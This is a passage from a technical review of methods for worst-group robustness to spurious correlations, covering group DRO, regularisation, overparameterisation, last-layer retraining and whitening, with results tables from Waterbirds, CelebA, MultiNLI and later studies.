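| Setting | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
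| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With standard training, ERM and group DRO both fit nearly every training example, and group DRO gains little or nothing over ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, ERM makes most of its mistakes where the background is misleading. Sagawa and colleagues reported in a talk that its error rates were 0.4% for landbirds on land and 5% for waterbirds on water, but 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. Group DRO improved on ERM by 17 points on this dataset, although both networks fitted the training data perfectly. The group weights may have influenced which of the many perfectly fitting networks training produced.

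Regularisation without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy on both image tasks. When a network cannot fit every training example, the average loss rises least if the errors fall on small groups. On Waterbirds, the early-stopped ERM network had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. Group DRO prevents this because its objective rises with the loss of the worst-performing group. With either form of regularisation, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the image tasks was between 84.6% and 88.3%. In the early-stopping runs, its average accuracy was one to three percentage points below ERM's.

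These settings put ERM at a disadvantage because nobody tuned the penalty or stopping time for it. Sagawa and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which they tuned both for each method, using worst-group validation accuracy to choose the stopping time. They also included upweighting, which draws training examples from every group equally often. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

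| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Upweighting | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Even with this tuning, ERM gained at most seven points over standard training. On the photographs, upweighting achieved most of group DRO's gain, so giving small groups enough weight matters more there than the exact form of the objective. On MultiNLI, upweighting did worse than ERM because it fitted the rare group at the expense of the others.

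The evidence for strong weight penalties comes only from the image networks. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalties on BERT, from 0.01 to 10, and each gave worst-group accuracy similar to or worse than training with no penalty. On the image tasks, they had to reduce the learning rate when they raised the penalty, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA, to keep training stable. Some of the effect in the table could therefore come from the lower learning rate.

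### An allowance for small groups

Regularisation narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, but the gap still differed between groups. For a network trained on Waterbirds with group DRO and a strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. A small group's training loss therefore underestimates its loss on new examples, so group DRO can prioritise the wrong group.

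Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an allowance for estimation error to each group's training loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\left\{\hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant that the analyst tunes. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Suppose the training loss is 0.20 for the waterbirds and 0.30 for the landbirds. Plain group DRO would prioritise the landbirds, but the adjusted losses are 0.47 and 0.33, so the adjusted version prioritises the waterbirds. The same allowance would have no effect on ERM, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

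With a strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C = 4$ it overcorrected, and the larger groups lost accuracy. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so this is a difference of two photographs. We would expect a smaller gain on CelebA because, for any given $C$, the gap between the allowances for the largest and smallest groups is only a fifth as large as on Waterbirds.

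The allowance is a rule of thumb that depends only on group size, but the trace formula shows that a small group can have low estimation error if it resembles the majority. Tuning $C$ cannot account for this resemblance, because $C$ scales every group's allowance by the same factor.

### Lower variance or less memorisation?

A smaller gap between training and test accuracy may indicate lower variance, but it does not show that a penalty helped. For the doctor who estimated a drug's effect from four patients, the unpenalised slope has an expected squared error of 3 on those patients and 5 on a new one, a gap of 2. With the ridge penalty that halves the slope, the errors are 3.5 and 4.5, so the gap falls to 1 and predictions for new patients improve. If the drug's true effect were three points per unit instead of one, the same penalty would give errors of 5.5 and 6.5. The gap would still be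 1, but the error on a new patient would be higher than the 5 expected without the penalty. The gap measures how closely the fit follows the noise in the training outcomes, and the bias that the penalty adds does not affect it.

For ERM networks on Waterbirds, early stopping cut the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group from 40 points to less than one, but worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 6.7%. Early stopping added far more systematic error for the worst group than any variance it removed. Regularisation by itself therefore fails the fourth premise on these two image tasks. With group DRO on CelebA, a strong penalty narrowed the gap from 59 points to 7 while worst-group training accuracy stayed above 93%. This is consistent with the penalty reducing variance while adding little bias.

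Another explanation for the group DRO results is that regularisation helps mainly by keeping the objective active. A large network can memorise 56 waterbirds on land without learning what distinguishes a waterbird from a landbird. Their training loss is then near zero, and group DRO stops working on them. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents this, so the loss stays high enough to push the network towards features that also work on new birds. The identical accuracy of ERM and group DRO on CelebA under standard training supports this explanation, because the objective evidently had no effect there.

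The two explanations can both be true, since the effect of a memorised example on predictions depends on which examples were in the sample. Only repeated training on fresh samples, with and without regularisation, could separate them, and Sagawa and colleagues did not do this. The standard deviations they report describe only the uncertainty from the number of test examples. Their experiments establish that combining regularisation with a group objective improves worst-group accuracy, but not how much of the gain comes from lower estimator variance.

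### Replications with less data and larger models

The April 2026 replication *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested group DRO under much harsher conditions than Sagawa and colleagues did. It used 800 training images for most datasets, with only eight from each minority group, and applied group DRO to correct networks already trained with ordinary ERM. Both classes have a minority group in the symmetric versions of a dataset, but only one does in the asymmetric versions. The inferred labels in the last column come from a tool that clusters images by the parts that influenced the network's decision. The tool gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions.

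| Task (spurious feature) | Before | Group DRO, true group labels | Group DRO, inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square, symmetric | 1.8 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Same, asymmetric | 12.0 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| Smiling (watermark), symmetric | 7.3 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| Same, asymmetric | 1.0 | 42.7 | – |
| Blond hair (gender), symmetric | 38.2 | 39.4 | – |
| Same, asymmetric | 40.6 | 43.0 | – |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital), symmetric | 9.2 | 53.9 | – |
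| Same, asymmetric | 42.1 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 48.1 | 66.7 | 59.3 |

With true labels, worst-group accuracy rose in eight of nine cases, but on the hair-colour task popularised by Sagawa and colleagues the gains were only two and four photographs out of 165. The researchers suggest two reasons: the networks started with almost no training loss, and eight photographs cannot represent all blond men. The first reason cannot fully explain the small gains, because the networks for the squares and tissue tasks had also fitted their minority examples perfectly, yet improved by at least 33 points. A weight penalty of 0.1 usually worked best among the five values tried, from 0.01 to 1. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that group DRO needs a penalty much larger than the default, although the study reports no unpenalised run for comparison.

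A rival method that generates new minority images had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO in six of the nine cases and lower accuracy in two. It alters training images until the network's prediction changes, then keeps the altered images for which a teacher's prediction differs from the network's. The teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, so the method had information that group DRO lacked. This result fits the second premise, that a shortage of minority examples is a large part of the problem.

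Results for language models are mixed. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to classify messages between patients and clinicians. The groups were nine kinds of communication, with 26 to 930 annotated examples each. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO scored an average of 1.9 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers attribute this to group weights that fluctuate when a small batch of training examples contains few members of a group. Their alternative, which smooths each group's loss over time and gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult, scored an average of 2.2 points higher than standard group DRO.

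Fodeh and colleagues also tested stronger regularisation, which lowered the validation loss in all nine groups. The highest group loss fell from about 0.34 to 0.29 and the lowest from about 0.22 to 0.21. So stronger regularisation can help the worst group of a language model, even though none of the seven penalties helped BERT. However, the experiment measured validation loss, and a lower loss need not mean fewer wrong labels.

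### Regularisers that use the groups

Several newer methods make the regulariser itself depend on the groups. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, start from the observation that a few dozen examples may not represent a group well. Group DRO allows the groups' shares to change but takes each group's training examples as typical of it. Their version also allows each example to move a distance of up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ in the space of the network's last-layer features, in whichever direction raises the loss most. For small distances this is approximately the same as minimising

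$$\ell + \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}\,\|\nabla_z \ell\|,$$

where $z$ stands for the features of an example. The added term penalises predictions that change sharply when the features change slightly. On Waterbirds, the penalty is about eight times as strong for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. The allowance in group adjustment has the same dependence on $n_g$ but only changes which group gets priority, whereas this penalty also limits how the network may fit the group.

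On the original versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of coloured digits, the method's worst-group accuracy was 0.2 to 1.1 points higher than group DRO's. Jo and colleagues then changed the minority group between training and testing. When the blond men in training had no glasses and those in the test set all wore them, group DRO reached 59.8% and the new method 72.1%. On a version of Waterbirds with waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test set, group DRO reached 91.7% and the new method 93.7%. In the original datasets, a minority group's training and test examples differ mainly through sampling, which is the case the factor $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ is meant for. The gains there were small, so the method seems more useful against real changes within a group than against sampling error.

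Some of the apparent error on Waterbirds arises because three species of landbird are labelled "waterbird" in the dataset. When Jo and colleagues corrected these labels, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO was 94.1%, compared with 90.6% on the original data.

A different approach penalises only the reliance on the spurious feature. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compute the average last-layer features, or embedding, of each group. The average difference between backgrounds for the same kind of bird gives a spurious direction, and the average difference between kinds of bird on the same background gives a core direction. Let $s$ and $c$ measure how strongly the classifier uses each direction. In their theoretical model, the worst-group error is typically

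$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s - c}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. They therefore add a penalty that rises with $s$ and falls with $c$ to the worst-group loss. An ordinary weight penalty shrinks useful and misleading coefficients alike. This one resembles the separate ridge penalties that helped both groups in the linear example, with the group labels indicating what to shrink.

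In a test on coloured digits where colour agreed with the label 95% of the time, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%. When colour agreed 99% of the time, accuracy was 56.0% with the penalty and 38.7% with group DRO. When one group was missing from training, it was 59.6% with the penalty and 44.1% with group DRO. On CelebA, the penalty reached 91.4%, and a simpler penalty on the overall size of the embeddings did equally well. On MultiNLI, the original penalty reached 76.8%, while the simpler one reached 66.8%, no better than ERM.

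*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) penalises the information that the classifier's outputs carry about the background. Adding this penalty to group DRO raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier on fixed Waterbirds features from 67.3% to 69.4% over five random seeds, while average accuracy hardly changed.

### Baselines and group labels

The size of these improvements depends heavily on which version of group DRO is used for comparison. Park and colleagues report 91.2% on Waterbirds for their method and 78.6% for group DRO, a figure they took from an earlier benchmark. But Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% with a tuned group DRO, so the newer method shows no advantage over it on this dataset. Papers in this literature often reuse earlier figures. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, takes all its group DRO results from earlier papers, so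 agreement between such papers is not always independent confirmation.

All these forms of group DRO also require a group label for each training example, although the labels can be imperfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which split the data into 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy for the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty. Inferred labels were much less reliable in the reproducibility study, where worst-group accuracy on the asymmetric tissue images was lower with them than before the correction.

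Group labels also matter when analysts choose the penalty, the stopping time and $C$. Sagawa and colleagues could tune these fairly precisely on Waterbirds because they had split each kind of bird in the validation set equally between land and water. They warn that tuning would be noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set. A validation set of the same size with the training proportions would contain about 14 waterbirds on land. Classifying one of these birds differently would change the group's measured accuracy by about seven points, more than the entire gain from group adjustment.

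## Model size, memorised minority examples and retraining the last layer

The group DRO experiments did not settle whether regularisation helps by lowering variance or by preventing memorisation. The case for memorisation is that an overparameterised model can fit its training data in many ways, and training may regularly produce a fit that relies on the spurious feature and memorises the few examples where that feature misleads. If this happens with every training sample, the minority's error is mostly bias, and the third premise fails.

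### Minority error in larger models

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) followed up the group DRO experiments by varying the size of the model in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They used importance weights to give every group the same total weight in training. On CelebA, they increased the width of a small ResNet in steps from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed the photographs through a fixed pretrained network and fitted a logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs. They also simulated data with a known spurious feature. The table gives the worst group's error in percent.

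| Data | Best small model, training | Best small model, test | Large models that fit the training data exactly, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4 | 25.6 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds | 17.7 | 26.6 | 42.4 at best |
| Simulation | low | 28.5 | about 55 |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so an analyst who chose the size by average error would have picked a model that performed poorly on the minority groups. The large models had their highest error rates on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they had fitted every training example from those groups.

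An error above 50% in a two-way choice is evidence of bias. If, for every blond man, most networks trained on fresh samples gave the right answer, the expected error on each man would be below 50%, and so would the average. So if an error above 60% is typical of repeated training, there must be some blond men whom most networks get wrong.

The simulation used 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority, with 100 core inputs that carried the label and 100 spurious inputs that carried an attribute correlated with it. The core inputs were much noisier, with a variance of 100 against 1 for the spurious inputs. Large models had higher worst-group error than small ones only when the majority was large enough and the spurious inputs were at least about as informative as the core inputs. When Sagawa and colleagues removed the signal from the spurious inputs, large models had the lowest worst-group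 error, even though the minority was as small as before. Large models also did best when the groups were equal in size.

### What it costs to memorise an example

To explain this, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise inputs. The label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is $y$ plus noise, and the spurious feature is $a$ plus noise. The majority has $a = y$ and the minority has $a = -y$. Each example's noise inputs form a vector with a squared length of about $v$. If $N$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal. The model can then memorise an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its coefficients, which changes the prediction for that example and almost no others.

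When a logistic regression can separate the training data perfectly and has no penalty, gradient descent gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier. Up to scale, this is the shortest coefficient vector that puts every training example on the correct side by at least 1:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

The two real features give person $i$ a margin $m_i$. If $m_i$ is below 1, the noise inputs must supply the remaining $1-m_i$, which adds $(1-m_i)^2/v$ to the squared length. In an example with 1,000 people, 10 are in the minority, $v=1$, the spurious feature has no noise, and the core feature has a noise variance of 1.

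1. A model with a coefficient of 1 on the spurious feature gives everyone in the majority a margin of exactly 1, so it memorises none of them. Each minority member has a margin of $-1$ and costs $2^2 = 4$. The squared length is $1 + 10\times 4 = 41$.
2. A model that uses only the core feature treats both groups alike, but noise leaves many people in both groups short of the required margin. Even with the best coefficient, the cost averages about 0.46 per person, for a squared length of about 463.

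The shorter vector uses the spurious feature and memorises the minority. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, in general, the squared length needed grows with the number of minority examples when the vector uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples when it uses the core feature.

The real solution can use both features. Adding up the costs gives the quantity that it minimises:

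$$w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + \frac1v\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\,1-m_i)^2.$$

This is an ordinary penalised loss, without weights, for a model with only the two real features. Sagawa and colleagues do not write it this way, but it follows from their model when the noise vectors are orthogonal. A classifier that memorises everything therefore uses the real features much as a tiny model would if it were trained on the average loss. With a minority of 1% and plenty of data, the best coefficients are about 1.0 on the spurious feature and 0.2 on the core feature, and the classifier mislabels almost every new member of the minority. With groups of equal size, the spurious coefficient is zero and the error is 16% in both groups. The minority error in the 1% case is bias, because more data with the same proportions would not remove it.

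Sagawa and colleagues' main theorem states that the worst-group error of the maximum-margin classifier is at least 2/3, with high probability, when all of the following hold:

- The majority makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, and there are at least 100 minority examples. Together these require at least 200,000 majority examples.
- The core feature has a noise variance of at least 1.
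- The spurious feature has a noise variance of at most $1/(16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}}))$, which is 0.004 for 200,000 majority examples.
- The squared length $v$ of the noise vectors is at most $n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$, and there are enough noise inputs.

The comparison is a reweighted model with no noise inputs, the same majority share, a core noise variance of 1 and a noise-free spurious feature. Its worst-group error is below 1/4 in large samples. The theorem's conditions are far more extreme than those of any of the benchmarks, but the simulation produced the same failure with a 10% minority.

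### Why weights lose their effect

The large models failed despite importance weights that should have protected the minority. In the example, balancing the groups gives each minority member 99 times the weight of a majority member. Once a logistic regression separates the data, it can always lower its loss by making all its coefficients larger. Let $R$ be the length of the coefficient vector, and let $m$ now be an example's margin when the vector is scaled to length 1. For large $R$, the loss on an example with weight $\omega$ is about

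$$\omega\, e^{-Rm} = e^{-R\,(m - \log\omega/R)}.$$

A weight of 99 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by $4.6/R$, which is 0.46 when $R=10$ and 0.0046 when $R=1{,}000$. This effect shrinks as $R$ grows, so weighted and unweighted training approach the same maximum-margin classifier.

A ridge penalty or early stopping keeps $R$ from growing, so the weights continue to affect the fitted model. Regularisation therefore has a benefit that does not depend on lowering variance. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models and raised their average error, while small models hardly changed. This benefit may also partly explain why group DRO needed a strong penalty on the image tasks.

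Subsampling works where reweighting fails because it removes examples that the model would have to fit. Discarding 980 of the 990 majority examples reduces the squared norm needed to fit the data with the core feature from 463 to about 10, while the squared norm needed with a coefficient of 1 on the spurious feature stays at 41. On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the photographs. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the photographs with reweighting, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. With subsampled data, larger models had lower average and worst-group errors.

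Subsampling leaves less data, which increases variance. In the example, 20 people remain, and the core coefficient estimated from them would vary a great deal from one sample to the next. CelebA still has about 5,500 photographs after subsampling, and the gain there suggests that the benefit of removing the bias towards the spurious feature outweighed the added variance.

### A loss that keeps its effect

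Discarding data is not the only remedy. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, study a loss with three adjustable constants for each group $g$:

$$\omega_g \log\!\big(1 + e^{-\Delta_g\, y f(x) + \iota_g}\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's score. The weight $\omega_g$ loses its effect as the scores grow. So does the shift $\iota_g$, because for small losses it only multiplies the loss by $e^{\iota_g}$, like another weight. The factor $\Delta_g$ multiplies the score itself, so its effect grows along with the scores. A small $\Delta_g$ forces the model to give that group a larger margin.

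Behnia and colleagues set $\Delta_g$ to roughly the group's share of the training data. With 990 majority and 10 minority members, the factors are 0.99 and 0.01. They show that, with enough inputs, training fits the majority to scores of about $\pm 1.01$ and the minority to scores of $\pm 100$. In very high dimensions, the coefficient vector is close to a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its target score. The two groups contribute equally to this sum, since $990 \times 1.01$ and $10 \times 100$ are both about 1,000, so their core signals add up and their spurious signals cancel.

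They prove that the worst-group error is then at most

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{c\,R_+}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, $R_+$ is the combined strength of the core and spurious signals and $c$ is a constant. The bound holds however unequal the groups are. It requires the core signal to be at least as strong as the spurious one and $d$ to exceed a multiple of $n^2\log n$, which is far more inputs than interpolation needs. The proof also covers only linear classifiers and a simplified, exponential form of the loss. With only the additive shifts, by contrast, the error need not approach zero when the groups are unequal and the spurious signal is strong. An overparameterised model can therefore serve a minority well without an explicit penalty, provided that the loss affects which of the perfect fits training approaches.

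### When more parameters help the minority

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, reach the opposite conclusion about model size. They study regression with two groups whose inputs have the same distribution but whose true coefficients, $\beta_0$ for the minority and $\beta_1$ for the majority, differ. Their model resembles a two-layer network in which the first layer computes random features of the inputs and training fits only the second. If many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly, training selects the one with the smallest norm. They derive the minority's error in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and random features all grow in proportion. In the curves they plot from these formulas, once the model has enough features to fit the training data exactly, adding more never increases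 the minority's error, whatever the majority's share and the angle between $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$.

Part of this is a fall in variance. What Maity and colleagues call the variance term is $\tau^2\mathcal V$, where $\tau^2$ is the label noise and $\mathcal V$ depends on the size of the model and the sample but not on how the groups differ. This is only the label-noise part of estimator variance, and the part that comes from who enters the sample does depend on the groups. If $\delta = \beta_1-\beta_0$ and the majority's share is $\pi$, one of the terms they count as bias is

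$$\|\delta\|^2\,\pi(1-\pi)\,\mathcal V.$$

It contains the same factor $\mathcal V$. Group membership cannot be determined from the inputs, so the difference between the groups acts like extra label noise with variance $\pi(1-\pi)\|\delta\|^2$. With a majority of 80% and opposite coefficient vectors of length 1, this is $0.16\times 4 = 0.64$. A larger model reduces this variance too.

Maity and colleagues had first tried plain linear regression, which can show the reverse. Even if the groups have identical coefficients of length 1, the error with $\gamma$ inputs per example, for $\gamma > 1$, is

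$$\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big) + \frac{\tau^2}{\gamma-1}.$$

With a noise variance of 0.1, the error rises from 0.60 at two inputs per example to 0.91 at ten. The part due to label noise falls from 0.10 to 0.01, but the rest rises from 0.50 to 0.90. In this model, each new parameter comes with a new input, so a fixed number of examples determines less of the true coefficient vector. In the random-feature model, the number of inputs stays fixed while the number of features grows. Maity and colleagues preferred the second model partly because its predictions agree with experiments on neural networks.

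Those experiments come from Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They trained image and language networks of different depths and widths with ordinary ERM, without weighting the examples. Increasing model size almost never hurt worst-group performance. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and on Waterbirds the 152-layer ResNet had a worst-group error about 18% lower than the 18-layer version. Size made little difference on CelebA. For networks trained from scratch, worst-group performance neither improved nor worsened with size.

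| Setting | Training | What grows | Effect on the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA and Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues | Importance weights | Network width or random features | Harm |
| The same data | Subsampling | Network width or random features | Benefit |
| Two-group regression, Maity and colleagues | ERM | Random features, inputs fixed | Benefit or no harm |
| Two-group regression, Maity and colleagues | ERM | Number of inputs | Harm if the noise is low |
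| Pretrained networks, Pham and colleagues | ERM | Depth or width | Benefit or no clear effect |

The studies disagree mostly because they make different comparisons. Weighting the training examples gives a small model good worst-group accuracy, but a large model loses that benefit. Under ERM, small models don't have that benefit either, and Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM gave high worst-group error at every model size. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Pham and colleagues.

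The regression results also differ because no input is spurious in the model of Maity and colleagues. The groups have the same inputs and differ only in how those inputs relate to the outcome, so a model cannot fit the majority through a convenient feature and memorise the rest. The type of outcome matters too. When Maity and colleagues simulated classification instead of regression, larger models helped the minority if the angle between the two groups' coefficient vectors was less than 90 degrees and harmed it if the angle was greater. With an obtuse angle, inputs that favour one label in the majority tend to favour the other in the minority, much as a water background does for landbirds.

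Maity and colleagues warn against using a larger model to help minority groups. In their theory, subsampling usually helps them much more than increasing model size when the groups differ a lot. When the groups are nearly alike, subsampling can be slightly worse than ERM because it discards useful data.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a large network has learned to recognise birds as well as backgrounds, an analyst may only need to change how it combines the two. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with deep feature reweighting, which also benefited from learned weights on Waterbirds. They trained each network with ERM on the unbalanced data, then fitted a new last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group.

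For a two-way choice, the new layer of a ResNet-50 has about 2,000 coefficients, compared with about 25 million parameters in the whole network. The balanced sets were still small relative to the number of features, so Kirichenko and colleagues reduced variance by adding a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero, and by averaging the results from ten balanced subsets.

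The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Its spurious feature is the mention of demographic groups.

| Dataset | ERM | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points compared with ERM. Unlike group DRO, retraining needs group labels only for the held-out set, though it also uses that set to fit the model.

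To check whether networks trained on Waterbirds had learned to recognise birds, Kirichenko and colleagues tested them on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network that had never seen a waterbird on land or a landbird on water scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on the grey ones. Training on grey backgrounds from the start gave 95.5%, hardly better. The networks had therefore learned the bird features, and the error came from the weight that the last layer gave to the background. Much of this learning may have come from ImageNet, on which the networks had been pretrained.

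Retraining the last layer fails when the network has not learned the right features. In one test, each image showed a handwritten digit, the spurious feature, above a photograph of a car or truck, the true one. A new last layer could reliably recover the vehicle feature when the training data included a few exceptions to the link between digit and label, but not when the digit predicted the label perfectly. Another experiment retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with altered textures, to make it rely more on shape. On images where shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images gave 81.4%.

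Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. It could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained models were still susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Fewer parameters or better balance?

Retraining the last layer both fits fewer parameters and uses balanced data. If fitting fewer parameters were enough, retraining on held-out data with the original imbalance should also help. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects by varying the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority's, independently in the first stage of training and in the held-out data, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Retraining gave significant gains over ERM only when the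 held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. When the held-out data were less balanced, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer also correlated closely with that of a whole network trained with ERM at the same group balance, at above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Most of the benefit therefore comes from changing the trade-off between the groups, and there is little sign that lower variance in the last layer helps by itself. Variance in the features could still matter, since retraining the last layer leaves them unchanged.

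Exactly balanced groups did not always give the best results. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the held-out groups approached equal size, and on the standard dataset ERM did better than every version of retraining that Hill and colleagues tried. Pan and colleagues suggest using their formulas to choose the group mixture for last-layer retraining instead of always making the groups equal.

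The same experiments raise doubts about how well the maximum-margin theory describes practice. After ten times the usual number of training steps, the retrained last layer still differed clearly from the maximum-margin classifier. A group's smallest margin in the held-out data also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. The theory explains what happens to weights if training continues indefinitely, but real training may stop long before the weights lose all their effect.

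Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) nevertheless derived a useful method from that theory in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small coefficient to separate the classes, so both the maximum-margin classifier and an ordinary ridge penalty favour it. If a spurious feature has five times the spread of the core feature, it can have the same effect on the score with 1/25 of the ridge penalty. Whitening removes this advantage by rotating and rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

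Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on simulated data like those in Sagawa and colleagues' analysis, with 90% of examples in the majority. When both features have little noise and there are more noise inputs than examples, their theorem gives the core feature an effect of about 0.97 on the score and the spurious feature an effect of about 0.02, regardless of the spurious feature's scale.

On Waterbirds, whitening before fitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, without using group labels to fit the model. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, perhaps because negation words are not a high-variance feature. Combined with deep feature reweighting, it improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but not significantly on the other two datasets. Whitening also increases the estimator's variance, because it scales up directions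 that contain little except noise as well as useful ones. Holstege and colleagues limit this by adjusting the estimated variances before rescaling.

The gains from whitening are consistent with the ridge calculation but hard to explain by lower estimator variance. In that calculation, a uniform penalty shrinks the coefficients of low-variance features most. If a minority group depends on such a feature, an analyst can help the group by changing what the penalty acts on, without making the penalty stronger.

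### Evidence from large pretrained models

Pham and colleagues' advice to use a larger pretrained model when group labels are missing does not reliably apply to newer systems. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 image-text matching models from 16 families. Model size had a correlation of 0.68 with overall performance but only 0.05 with robustness to several spurious features at once. When models differed only in size, the larger ones gained an average of 2.6% in ImageNet accuracy but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a set of car photographs with misleading backgrounds and objects.

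*From What to How* (2025) found the opposite for CLIP, a model of this kind. Larger versions were consistently better at distinguishing real members of an ImageNet class from images that contained only a cue associated with it. But this study measured how well a model ranks the real members above the other images, which can improve without any gain for the group with the lowest accuracy. The 2026 study is broader and reports worst-group accuracy, so it is more direct evidence about minority groups.

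Models that answer questions about images also rely on spurious cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that accuracy was 31 to 50 percentage points lower on synthetic images with a misleading cue than on images without one. Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Fine-tuning on a varied set of such images helped, even with cues that were not in the fine-tuning data. As the share of these images in the fine-tuning data rose, accuracy on them improved further, but accuracy on ordinary images fell. This resembles the trade-off between groups that importance weights produce in smaller models.

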